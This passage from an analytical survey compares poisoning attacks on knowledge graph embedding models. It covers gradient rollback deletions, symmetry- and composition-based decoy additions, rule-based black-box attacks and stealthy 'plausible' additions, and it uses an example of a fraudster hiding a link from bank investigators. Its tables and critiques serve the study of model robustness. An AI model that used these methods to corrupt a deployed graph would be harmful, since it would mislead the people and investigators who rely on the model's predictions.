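The theorem implies that the more stable a model is, the smaller the possible error in gradient rollback's estimates. Limiting the length of the vectors makes the model more stable, and on the small Nations graph, it made the estimates follow the retrained model more closely.

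### The remove-and-retrain tests

For each test query, Lawrence and colleagues used gradient rollback to find the triple that most influenced the model's top answer, then deleted it and retrained the model from scratch. They recorded how often the answer's probability fell and how often a different answer ranked first. As a control, they deleted a random triple that shared an entity or the relation with the prediction. They used the whole test set for Nations and 100 queries each for FB15k-237 and the film-rating graph MovieLens. The table gives the results for a single deletion, in percent.

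| Graph and model | Probability fell, random | Probability fell, rollback | Top answer changed, random | Top answer changed, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations, DistMult | 54 | 93 | 18 | 38 |
| Nations, ComplEx | 59 | 90 | 13 | 38 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 59 | 77 | 35 | 38 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 72 | 80 | 69 | 65 |
| MovieLens, DistMult | 53 | 68 | 3 | 20 |
| MovieLens, ComplEx | 53 | 73 | 5 | 29 |

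Gradient rollback clearly finds triples that matter on Nations and MovieLens. On FB15k-237, deleting the triple it chooses lowers DistMult's probability in 77% of cases, compared with 59% for a random neighbour. With 100 queries, that difference is probably not due to chance. But the deletion changes the top answer in only 38% of cases, compared with 35% for a random neighbour, and for ComplEx gradient rollback does slightly worse than random. An attacker wants to change the top answer, so a single deletion chosen by gradient rollback had no clear value on this graph.

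Deleting more triples changed more predictions. With ten deletions per query, gradient rollback changed DistMult's top answer on FB15k-237 in 58% of cases, compared with 45% for random deletions. When Lawrence and colleagues deleted every triple with a positive estimated influence, the rate rose to 85%, compared with 59% for random deletions, but this removed an average of 2,900 triples per prediction.

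Both measures record only whether something changed. A fall in probability from 0.900 to 0.899 counts as much as a fall to 0.1, so the 77% does not measure the size of the damage. Lawrence and colleagues also plotted the estimated probability after a deletion against the actual probability after retraining and found high correlations, but these do not show that the method estimates the change well. If three predictions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 before the deletion and 0.8, 0.45 and 0.1 after retraining, then guessing that nothing will change gives a perfect correlation with the actual probabilities.

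Some of the predictions the method explained may also have been training triples themselves. Lawrence and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring answer as the prediction, and they do not mention excluding answers already in the training graph. For any such prediction, the obvious triple to delete was the prediction itself.

The individual explanations in the paper are plausible. For the prediction that Lycoming County uses the US dollar, gradient rollback selected the fact that Delaware County does too, and both counties are in Pennsylvania. For the release of *Inception* in Denmark, it selected the Danish release of *Bird*, another Warner Bros. film. In both cases the selected triple has the same relation and object as the prediction. FB15k-237 probably contains many more facts about places that use the dollar and films released in Denmark, so deleting one of them may well have little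 effect.

On Nations, Lawrence and colleagues also compared gradient rollback with CRIAGE, using a DistMult model trained with the sigmoid loss that CRIAGE requires. The table shows the percentage of times the top answer changed.

| Deletions | Random | CRIAGE | Gradient rollback, same object only | Gradient rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 25 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| 5 | 14 | 48 | 62 | 66 |
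| 10 | 20 | 68 | 68 | 73 |

Gradient rollback kept most of its advantage under CRIAGE's same-object rule, so its wider choice of triples explains little of that advantage. The two methods were almost equal at lowering the probability after one deletion, with 91% for CRIAGE and 92% for gradient rollback. On MovieLens, gradient rollback took three minutes to find an explanation, while CRIAGE took three hours.

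### The attack test

Bhardwaj and colleagues included gradient rollback in their common test of 2021, with one deletion per target. The targets' MRR started at 1.00.

| Graph and deletion | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, gradient rollback | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| WN18RR, random neighbour | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| FB15k-237, gradient rollback | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
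| FB15k-237, random neighbour | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On WN18RR, where the best scores brought the three multiplicative models below 0.30, gradient rollback did less damage than deleting a random neighbour. It pushed 10% of DistMult's targets out of first place, compared with 18% for random deletions, and 9% of ConvE's, compared with 21%. Useless estimates should on average do as much damage as random choices, so the shortfall on all three multiplicative models suggests that the scores steered the attack away from the triples that mattered.

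The figures above may reflect a programming error more than the method itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues later posted a notice with their code saying that the initial version had a mistake in its implementation of gradient rollback. For example, a program that compared subjects only with subjects and objects only with objects would miss most of the influence of a target's reverse triple, which is usually the best triple to delete on WN18RR. That mistake would fit the results, but it is only one of many possible mistakes.

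### Does the method ignore the target?

Bhardwaj and colleagues explained the poor result differently. They wrote that gradient rollback estimates a triple's influence by adding up its gradients over training, and so "does not account for the target triple."

This is true of the record, because the code adds up the changes without using the target. The estimate does depend on the target, because the user computes it by subtracting the total and rescoring the target. In the example, triple A contributed 0.6 to the object's embedding. A's influence is therefore 1.2 for a target whose subject and relation multiply to 2, −1.2 if they multiply to −2, and zero if they multiply to 0. The objection would apply to an attack that deleted the triple with the largest total regardless of the target.

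The algebra makes the poor result more puzzling. When x shares only the object with the target, gradient rollback's estimate in DistMult is exactly

φ(z, x) = v · γₒ(x)

where v = s∘r is the gradient of the target's score with respect to the object's vector, and γₒ(x) is the sum of all the steps that x caused in that vector. This is a dot product of gradients, added up over the whole of training. If the model spends most of its training near its final parameters, the ranking should be close to that of the ordinary gradient dot product, which brought DistMult down to 0.28 on WN18RR.

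TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is more similar to gradient rollback. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes TracIn as summing the dot products of the training example's gradient and the target's gradient over a series of saved checkpoints. TracIn therefore uses the target's gradient at each checkpoint, while gradient rollback uses only the final model for the target. This difference could matter if the vectors moved a long way early in training, but both methods still take the target into account.

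Because the record does not include the target, one training run can also serve any number of targets. *Traceprop* (2026) contrasts this kind of design with In-Run Data Shapley, which scores each training step against the evaluation data. Users of that method must therefore have the evaluation data before training starts or replay the training from checkpoints.

Gradient rollback differs meaningfully from the gradient dot product when two triples share more than one element, as a triple and its reverse do. It subtracts all the totals before multiplying the vectors. Suppose the target has s = 2, r = 1 and o = 1.5, which gives a score of 3, and the reverse triple contributed 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The score after the rollback is 1.6 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 1.30, so the estimated influence is 1.70, more than that of triple A. Gradient rollback should therefore favour the reverse triple.

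But the totals can grow larger than the vectors during long training. If the reverse triple's totals are 4, 2 and 0, the score after the rollback is (−2) · (−1) · 1.5 = 3, the same as before. The two sign changes cancel, so the most influential triple gets an estimated influence of zero. With hundreds of dimensions, the changes would rarely cancel exactly, but they could add considerable noise to the estimates for the triples that an attacker wants to find. Using a dot product instead would avoid this problem.

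### Does it work only with batches of one?

Models usually train on batches of many triples, with one update per batch. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested that gradient rollback is likely to work only with a batch size of one, because it has to attribute each change to a single triple.

This is a fair practical objection. Lawrence and colleagues set the batch size to one "to obtain exact values". If a batch contains three facts about Karl and the program records only the total change in Karl's vector, we can't work out how much of that change each fact caused.

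Gradient rollback could in principle work with larger batches. Under plain gradient descent, the batch's gradient is the sum of the triples' gradients, so the code could compute each one separately and record its share, though this would take more computation. Adam rescales the combined gradient before taking the step, so the step can't be divided exactly among the triples. But Adam already makes the record inexact at a batch size of one, and gradient rollback still did well on Nations and MovieLens.

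Training with small batches is slow. Lawrence and colleagues trained on FB15k-237 one triple at a time, and a single pass through the data took 17 minutes. A hundred passes would take more than a day, which may be why they made only one. Their DistMult model then had an MRR of 0.26 on the full test set, compared with 0.34 for the DistMult model that Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked.

### How far the two tests disagree

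The tests differed in almost every respect, which makes it hard to set one against the other.

| | Explanation test, 2020 | Attack test, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Nations, FB15k-237, MovieLens | WN18RR, FB15k-237 |
| Targets | the model's top answer, right or wrong | correct answers ranked first |
| Candidates for deletion | triples that share an entity or the relation | triples that share an entity |
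| Retraining | once for each target | once for all targets together |
| Loss | softmax (sigmoid on MovieLens and against CRIAGE) | softmax over all entities |
| Measures | fall in probability, change of top answer | MRR, Hits@1 |

The neighbourhoods affect the random control. Many of the 5,500 candidates for an average FB15k-237 prediction share only its relation, and deleting one of them will seldom affect the prediction much. The 2020 random control was therefore easier to beat than the 2021 one, where every candidate shared an entity with the target. The losses are similar on FB15k-237 and probably explain little.

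Hits@1 allows a rough comparison between the two tests because it records when a target falls from first place, which is the same event as a change of top answer. The results agree on FB15k-237, the only graph that both tests used. The table shows how often the top answer lost first place after one deletion.

| FB15k-237 | Gradient rollback | Random neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult, 2020 | 38% | 35% |
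| ComplEx, 2020 | 65% | 69% |
| DistMult, 2021 | 45% | 48% |
| ComplEx, 2021 | 49% | 49% |

Neither test found a clear advantage over a random neighbour. Two likely reasons are that the graph is dense and that many answers change whenever a model is retrained on it. Lawrence and colleagues' reported success on FB15k-237 comes from small falls in probability and from larger deletions, neither of which the 2021 test measured.

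Gradient rollback worked on Nations and MovieLens but not on WN18RR. The mistake in the code is a simpler explanation for this than a difference between the graphs. WN18RR ought to be the easier case, since a single triple there often provides most of the evidence for a target. Gradient rollback also beat CRIAGE on Nations but did worse on WN18RR, where CRIAGE lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.73 and gradient rollback only to 0.95, even though the softmax loss in the 2021 test did not suit CRIAGE.

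### What would settle it

A first check, requiring no retraining, would be to run a corrected version on WN18RR and count how often it selects the target's reverse triple when one exists. If it nearly always does, it should do about as much damage as the gradient scores, because both would delete the same triples.

A full experiment would train DistMult on WN18RR with plain gradient descent and a batch size of one, with larger batches, and with Adam. Each setup would run for one pass and for many, and each run would keep its own record for gradient rollback. The researchers would then delete one triple per target, chosen from the same neighbourhood by gradient rollback, by the gradient dot product or at random, and also retrain on the unchanged graph. They would keep the evaluation filter fixed, as Betz and colleagues did in 2022, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

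If gradient rollback did well with batches of one and badly with larger batches, Bhardwaj and colleagues' explanation based on batches would be correct. If it did well after one pass and badly after many, the growth of the totals would be the cause. If it did well under all these conditions, the 2021 result was probably due to the coding mistake.

WN18RR is sparse enough to test gradient rollback directly. Judging by the averages, a typical target has roughly eight neighbours, so retraining without each neighbour in turn would take about 800 runs for 100 targets. This would measure each neighbour's true influence and show whether gradient rollback ranks the most influential one first. The researchers could also report results for each target separately, as Lonardi and colleagues recommend.

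More recent comparisons have left out gradient rollback. Lonardi and colleagues tested four explanation methods in 2025, including CRIAGE and the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues. *eXpath* (2024) compares five single-fact explanation methods, and *KGExplainer* (2024) uses CRIAGE and a newer method, Kelpie, as its fact-based baselines. *LLMAtKGE* uses the direct attack and influence functions to represent white-box attacks. The poor result of 2021 may have discouraged people from trying gradient rollback again, but the need to instrument the training run is reason enough to prefer a method that works on a finished model.

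### What the attacker needs

Gradient rollback requires a record of the training run in addition to the usual white-box access. The attacker cannot work out from the final embeddings how much each triple contributed to them, since many different training histories can lead to the same vectors. Ordinary training programs do not keep such a record, but an insider could add the few lines of code that create it, or the attacker could steal it if the victim already keeps one to explain its predictions. For example, a bank that uses gradient rollback to show investigators why Joe appeared in the results would already have the record Karl needs.

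The attacker could instead repeat the training. An exact copy requires the training graph, the model's design and loss, the optimiser and its settings, and the same random choices of starting vectors, triple order and false answers. Without the random choices, the attacker can still train a similar model and apply gradient rollback to it. Subtracting the copy's totals from the victim's embeddings would be meaningless, because two runs with different starting vectors can arrange the same information differently. The attacker would have to use the copy's own vectors to choose a triple to delete, and hope that it matters as much to the victim's model. Neither Lawrence and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this.

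The method is also limited to deletions, because a triple that was never in the training data has no record to roll back. An attacker who can only add triples would need a separate rule, such as the one Bhardwaj and colleagues used, to turn an influential triple into a false one.

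## Adding facts that support a rival answer

Influence scores and gradient rollback find existing facts that support a target, so they suit deletions better than additions. An attacker who can only add facts has to overcome evidence that stays in the graph. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* by adding facts that strengthened a false rival triple, or decoy, until it outranked the target.

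For the target (Karl, works_with, Joe), Karl could use the decoy (Karl, works_with, Alice). Once the model ranks Alice above Joe, the investigator sees her name first, even if Joe's score has not fallen. CRIAGE-FT also raised a rival's score, but it estimated the effect of each edit from the curvature of the loss, whereas the decoy attack relies on patterns that KGE models learn from the graph.

To make the model predict the decoy, the attacker adds other false triples. Adding the decoy itself would not work, because the standard filter would then drop Alice from the ranking and Joe would stay first.

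### Symmetry, inversion and composition

The attack uses three patterns. The last column shows the triples that Bhardwaj adds to support the decoy about Alice.

| Pattern | Rule | Everyday example | False triples to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | If Ann is married to Ben, Ben is married to Ann | (Alice, works_with, Karl) |
| Inversion | (x, r′, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | If Karl owns an account, the account is owned by Karl | (Alice, has_employee, Karl) |
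| Composition | (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y) | My mother's husband is my father | (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice) |

The family example comes from *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a KGE model designed to represent all three patterns. The attack can work even if a pattern doesn't hold in reality. Having an employee is not the exact reverse of working with someone, but the added triple helps the decoy if the model treats the two relations as exact reverses.

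The attacker picks one decoy answer for the query (Karl, works_with, ?) and another for (?, works_with, Joe). An attack based on symmetry or inversion adds one false triple per decoy, so it needs two per target, while an attack based on composition adds two per decoy and needs four.

### Choosing the triples

The attacker first needs relations that fit the pattern. Symmetry requires no search because it reuses the target's own relation. For inversion and composition, Bhardwaj and colleagues search the learned relation vectors. In TransE, the vectors of inverse relations should add up to zero, and the vector of a composed relation should equal the sum of its parts. In multiplicative models, they look for an inverse whose element-by-element product with the target's relation is close to 1, and for a pair of relations whose product is close to the target's relation. The search always returns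 a result, even if the graph contains no suitable relation.

The next step, choosing the decoy entity, applies to all three patterns. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare three methods:

- The rank method takes the entity that the model ranks just below the correct answer, since its score needs the smallest push.
- The cosine method takes the entity whose vector is least similar to the correct answer's.
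- The soft truth method looks for the decoy that most violates the pattern. It converts scores to probabilities with a sigmoid and gives each rule the value 1 − b(1 − h), where b is the probability of the triples to be added and h is that of the decoy. The lowest value wins, which favours additions that the model finds plausible and a decoy that it does not.

Composition has a third step, in which the attacker chooses an entity, such as Acc_clean, to connect the two added triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the one with the highest soft truth value, on the grounds that it satisfies the pattern. But the decoy is already fixed, so the value is highest when b is lowest. If h is 0.2, a connection with b = 0.9 has a value of 0.28, and one with b = 0.01 has a value of 0.99. The formula therefore favors connections that are implausible under the model, because in logic "if A then B" counts as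 true whenever A is false.

All three steps use the learned embeddings, and splitting up the search keeps it fast. For 1,315 targets on WN18RR, the symmetry attack on DistMult took about three seconds, compared with 19 for the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues.

### From target to added triple

For example, if a DistMult model has Karl = (1, 1), works_with = (2, 1) and Joe = (1, 1), the target's score is 3. Three other people in the graph could serve as the decoy.

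| Candidate | Vector | Decoy's score | Soft truth | Cosine similarity to Joe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Bob | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Carol | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 | 0.93 | −0.95 |

The rank method selects Alice, the soft truth method selects Bob, and the cosine method selects Carol. DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so b equals h and the soft truth method always picks the decoy whose probability is closest to one half.

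Suppose the attacker uses symmetry with Alice and adds (Alice, works_with, Karl). Let one training step move each person's vector by 0.2 times the gradient of the new triple's score, with the relation held fixed. Alice moves to (1.4, 0.7) and Karl to (1.4, 1.1). The target's score rises from 3 to 3.9, but the decoy's rises from 2.5 to 4.69, so Joe falls to second place. An attacker trying to minimise the target's score would not have chosen this triple.

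With (Carol, works_with, Karl) instead, the same step moves Karl to (0.6, 0.9), which lowers Joe's score to 2.1 but raises Carol's only to −0.99. Carol's score needs more training to pass Joe's, but the steps would also be larger. Under binary cross-entropy, the loss that Bhardwaj and colleagues used here, the size of a step depends on how wrong the model is about the triple, so the first step for Carol's triple would be about twelve times as large as for Alice's.

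### The experiment

Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on WN18RR and FB15k-237. For each model, they targeted every test triple it ranked in the top ten, which gave 1,195 to 1,369 targets on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. They added the false triples for all targets together before retraining. For DistMult on WN18RR, the symmetry attack added at most 2,630 triples, or 3% of the training set, and the composition attack added at most twice as many.

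They also extended the two 2019 attacks to edit facts about both of the target's entities. The tables give MRR followed by Hits@1 in percent, using the decoy method that produced the lowest MRR for each pattern.

| WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 / 85% | 0.89 / 84% | 0.92 / 89% | 0.36 / 3% |
| Random, neighbourhood | 0.86 / 83% | 0.84 / 80% | 0.90 / 88% | 0.28 / 1% |
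| Direct attack | 0.82 / 81% | 0.76 / 74% | 0.90 / 87% | 0.24 / 1% |
| CRIAGE | 0.87 / 84% | – | 0.90 / 88% | – |
| Symmetry | 0.57 / 32% | 0.56 / 24% | 0.61 / 28% | 0.24 / 1% |
| Inversion | 0.83 / 82% | 0.80 / 79% | 0.89 / 85% | 0.25 / 1% |
| Composition | 0.85 / 80% | 0.82 / 70% | 0.88 / 83% | 0.53 / 27% |

| FB15k-237 | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.61 / 38% | 0.61 / 45% | 0.61 / 45% | 0.63 / 48% |
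| Random, neighbourhood | 0.54 / 40% | 0.54 / 40% | 0.56 / 41% | 0.60 / 45% |
| Direct attack | 0.53 / 39% | 0.51 / 38% | 0.54 / 39% | 0.57 / 42% |
| CRIAGE | 0.54 / 41% | – | 0.56 / 41% | – |
| Symmetry | 0.46 / 31% | 0.51 / 38% | 0.51 / 34% | 0.53 / 36% |
| Inversion | 0.54 / 40% | 0.53 / 39% | 0.55 / 40% | 0.58 / 42% |
| Composition | 0.56 / 42% | 0.55 / 40% | 0.56 / 41% | 0.63 / 49% |

The symmetry attack lowers the MRR of the three multiplicative models on WN18RR by about a third, far more than any earlier addition attack. Picking the best of three decoy methods after the fact slightly overstates the effect, but the rank method alone lowers these models' MRR to between 0.56 and 0.62. In Bhardwaj's later comparison on ComplEx, symmetry also lowered the MRR more than additions made by swapping an entity in an influential triple, which left it at 0.75.

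Most of the displaced targets probably did not fall far. After the symmetry attack on ComplEx, 24% of the correct answers still rank first. The others have an average reciprocal rank of about 0.42, between the values for second and third place, which is what one successful decoy per query should produce.

On FB15k-237, random additions account for much of the drop in MRR. The symmetry attack lowers it by a further 0.03 to 0.08 and barely beats the direct attack on ComplEx. Bhardwaj and colleagues again attribute the weaker effect to the dataset's density.

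### Why symmetry works on all four models

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that all four models are sensitive to symmetry. The reasons probably differ from model to model.

For every relation, DistMult gives a triple the same score when its subject and object are swapped. Adding (Alice, works_with, Karl) therefore has the same effect as adding the decoy itself, except that the filter does not remove Alice from the ranking.

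ComplEx behaves nearly the same way for symmetric relations, which account for many triples in WN18RR. The attack also succeeded on some one-way relations, such as hypernym, which links a word to a broader term. Bhardwaj suggests that the graph structure around those targets made them vulnerable.

ConvE treats subject and object differently, although Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the attack's effect on it to a symmetric scoring function. A more likely cause is again the training, which used one relation vector for both directions, so the added triple also teaches the model to answer Alice when the input is Karl and works_with, which is the decoy's own query. Many implementations give each relation a separate vector for the reverse direction, and the attack might do much less damage to a ConvE model trained that way.

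TransE cannot represent symmetry properly. Sun and colleagues explain that a symmetric relation forces its vector towards zero and pushes the related entities together. If TransE fits the added triple perfectly, Alice's vector plus the relation's vector equals Karl's. The decoy's distance is then twice the length of the relation's vector, so the decoy gains little unless that vector is short. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest instead that the false triple moves Karl's vector and so worsens the target's score. But many false triples about Karl could do that, and on WN18RR symmetry only ties with the direct attack at 0.24, with inversion at 0.25, so the result is weak evidence that TransE is especially sensitive to symmetry.

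More generally, a KGE model that can represent a pattern in theory may still predict the triples that match it no better than a model that cannot. *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found this in tests of seven models on two graphs.

### Why inversion and composition did worse

WN18RR and FB15k-237 have no inverse relations, so searching for one returns a poor substitute. For example, to attack a triple that lists John Travolta as an Italian American, the attacker added the claim that Italian American is a place in American English.

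Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the test on WN18, which does have inverse relations. Inversion was the most effective pattern against ComplEx, lowering its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84 and its Hits@1 from 99% to 68%. It left DistMult with an MRR of 0.79, barely lower than the 0.80 from random additions. Although TransE can represent inversion, the inversion attack was less effective against it than random additions, leaving an MRR of 0.51 compared with 0.46.

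The formula for finding an inverse may explain the DistMult result. In DistMult, (x, r, y) and (y, r′, x) have the same score when r and r′ are the same vector, so training should make inverse relations similar. But for r = (2, 1), the formula gives (0.5, 1) as the vector to search for. In ComplEx, inverse relations should be complex conjugates, whose product is 1 if every element has length 1, so the formula is more likely to find the right one.

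Composition had the opposite of the intended effect on TransE, raising the targets' MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. The decoys rose in rank too. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that adding compositions improved the model's predictions in general because WN18RR lacks them. However, Sun and colleagues list composition among the main patterns in WN18RR, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had formally measured the patterns in these graphs.

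Composition may not be the cause, because symmetry with the soft truth method also raised TransE's MRR, to 0.57. The original model was unusually weak in that it ranked only 3% of its targets first. If a symmetric relation's vector is close to zero, the entity nearest to Karl plus the relation is Karl himself, so he ranks first in his own query. The false triples might have removed this obstacle by pushing the vector away from zero.

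### Access, plausibility and deletions

Like the earlier gradient-based attacks, this is a white-box attack on a target known in advance. The added triples must stay in the target's neighbourhood, except for the link between a composition's two halves.

The attack does not check whether an added triple makes sense. To displace Judaism as Stanley Kubrick's religion, the rank method chose a sensible decoy, Agnosticism, but added the triple (Agnosticism, religion, Stanley Kubrick), which makes Kubrick the religion of Agnosticism. A simple type check would reject this triple. If the relation is symmetric, though, the false triple can be believable. For example, (Alice, works_with, Karl) looks normal and would appear in both Alice's and Karl's records.

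The method cannot select deletions, because each pattern predicts the decoy from triples that the attacker has to add to the graph. A useful deletion removes a fact that the target depends on, and none of the three steps measures that dependence. An attacker could reverse the reasoning and delete (Joe, works_with, Karl) if the graph contained it, since symmetry would then support the target. But the attacker would first have to search for existing triples that support the target. Bhardwaj does this with influence scores, and other attackers use rules learned from the graph alone.

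## Attacks without access to the model's parameters

The gradient, rollback and decoy attacks all use data from inside the model, such as its vectors or a record of its training. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues consider such access unrealistic in most cases and assume only that the attacker can query the model for scores. Betz and colleagues had already assumed even less access in 2022, with an attack that uses only the training graph.

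They reasoned that a KGE model's predictions depend largely on regularities in the graph, and that a program can find many of these regularities and express them as logical rules. If so, the model should depend on the same facts as the most reliable rule for a prediction.

### Finding the rule behind a prediction

The attacker first runs AnyBURL, a rule-learning program, on the training graph. Betz and colleagues gave it 100 seconds per graph and limited it to three short forms of rule. The table shows one rule of each form for the target (Karl, works_with, Joe), with made-up confidences.

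| Rule | Confidence | Facts needed for Karl and Joe | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Y works_with X, then X works_with Y | 0.92 | (Joe, works_with, Karl) | no |
| If X deposits Z and Z owned_by Y, then X works_with Y | 0.40 | (Karl, deposits, Acc), (Acc, owned_by, Joe) | yes |
| If X lives_in Country_K, then X works_with Joe | 0.01 | (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) | yes |

A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. Suppose the graph contains 50 pairs of people in which the first deposits money into an account that the second owns, and it records 20 of those pairs as working together. The second rule then has a confidence of 20/50, or 0.40.

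To attack the target, the program replaces X with Karl and Y with Joe, then checks which rules have all their facts in the graph. The first rule has the highest confidence but fails this check. The second is the best of the remaining two, so the program deletes one of its two facts at random. This is a form of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to the facts that best explain it. Choosing the edits takes about 0.05 seconds per target.

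Betz and colleagues kept the rules short because earlier work suggested that KGE models do not represent longer paths well. The program also applies only one rule at a time, so it can miss an explanation that chains several rules.

In FB15k-237, the attack explained the prediction that Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese with the rule that people have the nationality of the country where they were born. The rule has a confidence of 0.76, and the prediction depends on two facts, that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. The attack picks one of them at random to delete. Deleting her birthplace changes only her record and Tokyo's, but deleting Tokyo's location could affect predictions about everyone born there, and people are more likely to notice that it is missing.

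*eXpath* criticises the method for its simple rules and for not considering several rules that support the same prediction. It instead scores each fact by the number and confidence of the rules that use it. Sawashiro also lives in Tokyo, so the fact that Tokyo is in Japan may support her nationality in two ways, and would then be the better fact to delete.

To add a fact, the attacker alters the one that the deletion attack would have removed. If that fact is (Karl, deposits, Acc), the attacker replaces only Acc, using a random entity that is not the object of deposits in any training triple. The result might be (Karl, deposits, Country_K), which Betz and colleagues would call a "senseless statement".

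This makes the added facts easy to catch, because each puts an entity in a role it has never had in the graph. A defender could flag all such facts for review, though this would also flag some genuine new facts.

### How the rules compare with gradients

Betz and colleagues tested the attack with the same evaluation filter before and after retraining, which removed the main flaw in the 2021 experiment. For each model, the table compares the attack with the best result from the seven white-box methods they re-tested. The targets have an MRR of 1.00 before the attack.

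| Average MRR over five runs | ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion by rules | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.175 |
| WN18RR, best white-box deletion | 0.272 | 0.237 | 0.174 |
| WN18RR, addition by rules | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.878 |
| WN18RR, best white-box addition | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.927 |
| WN18RR, random addition | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| FB15k-237, deletion by rules | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
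| FB15k-237, best white-box deletion | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 |
| FB15k-237, addition by rules | 0.856 | 0.843 | 0.799 |
| FB15k-237, best white-box addition | 0.845 | 0.828 | 0.779 |
| FB15k-237, random addition | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.788 |

For deletions, the rule attack comes within 0.01 of the best white-box method on every model and both graphs. This comparison is slightly unfair to the rule attack, because the best white-box method changes from row to row. For example, comparing feature vectors by Euclidean distance gives the best result for ComplEx on WN18RR but leaves ConvE at 0.960. The rule attack works on all three models using the same procedure.

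For additions on WN18RR, the rules do more damage than any white-box method, and their advantage is largest on ConvE. On FB15k-237, they do less damage than the best white-box method, and on ConvE they do less damage than random additions.

On FB15k-237, the deletion results are close partly because no attack does much more damage than retraining alone. For DistMult, the rule-based attack adds 0.043 to the drop from retraining, and the best white-box method adds 0.048.

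*Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses learned rules to lower a model's overall accuracy instead of attacking chosen facts.

### Additions that make sense

Adding (Karl, deposits, Country_K) may damage the model, but anyone who reads the fact will know that something is wrong. You, Sheng and colleagues (2023) designed *MaSS* to add facts that fit the entities they describe. Unlike the rule attack, *MaSS* is meant to make the model predict a particular false fact.

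To make the model predict a false fact, the attacker adds an "indicative path", a chain of facts that leads from the false fact's subject to its object. If the false fact is (Karl, works_with, Alice), the path could be (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice). The composition attack of Bhardwaj and colleagues adds the same kind of path, but it needs the victim model's vectors to choose one.

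You and colleagues replace the vectors with a theoretical result, that the attack's success rate against an unknown model depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. TransE offers a simple illustration of why this might be so. Let s be Karl's vector, z the account's and o′ Alice's, and suppose the model has learned that works_with is the composition of the other two relations, so that r = r₁ + r₂. Then, by the triangle inequality,

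‖s + r − o′‖ ≤ ‖s + r₁ − z‖ + ‖z + r₂ − o′‖

The left side is the distance for the false fact, and the right side is the sum of the distances for the two facts on the path. If training reduces those two distances to 0.3 and 0.2, the distance for the false fact is at most 0.5. If the added facts conflict with the rest of the graph and their distances stay at 2 and 1.5, the limit is 3.5, so the distance for the false fact could still be large.

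This may be one reason why the composition attack, whose formula favours implausible links, did so badly.

The MaSS search looks for paths that serve the attack and meet two other conditions, the first being that the added facts satisfy semantic constraints. An account can have an owner but not a religion, so the search should avoid triples such as one that makes Stanley Kubrick the religion of Agnosticism. If plausible paths also succeed more often, excluding implausible ones does little to weaken the attack.

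The second condition is stealth, which You et al. define as preserving the model's normal function. The poisoned model should give wrong answers to the chosen queries and behave as usual on the rest. A bank that checked its model's accuracy after each retraining would then see nothing unusual.

This is a fairly weak test of stealth, because a handful of false triples will seldom change a model's overall accuracy on a graph the size of FB15k-237, however the attacker chooses them. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether someone reading Karl's record would spot the new account. The semantic constraints help there by making the false fact believable, but an investigator who asked the bank whether Karl had ever paid into Acc_clean would still discover the fraud.

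You et al. tested the attack on six KGE models and measured its success rate, which can't be compared directly with a fall in MRR. If the attack makes a model rank the false answer, Alice, first and the true answer, Joe, second, it has fully succeeded, but Joe's reciprocal rank has fallen only from 1 to 0.5. A deletion attack could lower Joe to rank 1,000 without moving any particular false answer into first place.

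### Comparing the text of triples

The rules AnyBURL learns do not depend on what names mean, so it would learn the same rules if every entity and relation had a code number instead of a name. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used the meanings of names. Their attack, PLM-Attack, relies on a pre-trained language model, a network that has learned from large amounts of text and can turn a phrase into a vector.

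PLM-Attack resembles the feature comparisons of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but it uses text vectors instead of the victim model's own. The language model encodes the triples, and the attacker looks for the neighbouring triple most closely related to the target. PLM-Attack also uses random walks, which start at an entity and repeatedly follow a randomly chosen edge. Two entities with many of the same neighbours tend to produce similar walks, even if their names have nothing in common.

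On a graph like WN18RR, text should be a good guide to which fact to delete. The target (breakable, derivationally_related_form, break) and its reverse contain the same words in a different order, so a language model will probably give them similar vectors. The best white-box attacks tend to delete this reverse fact.

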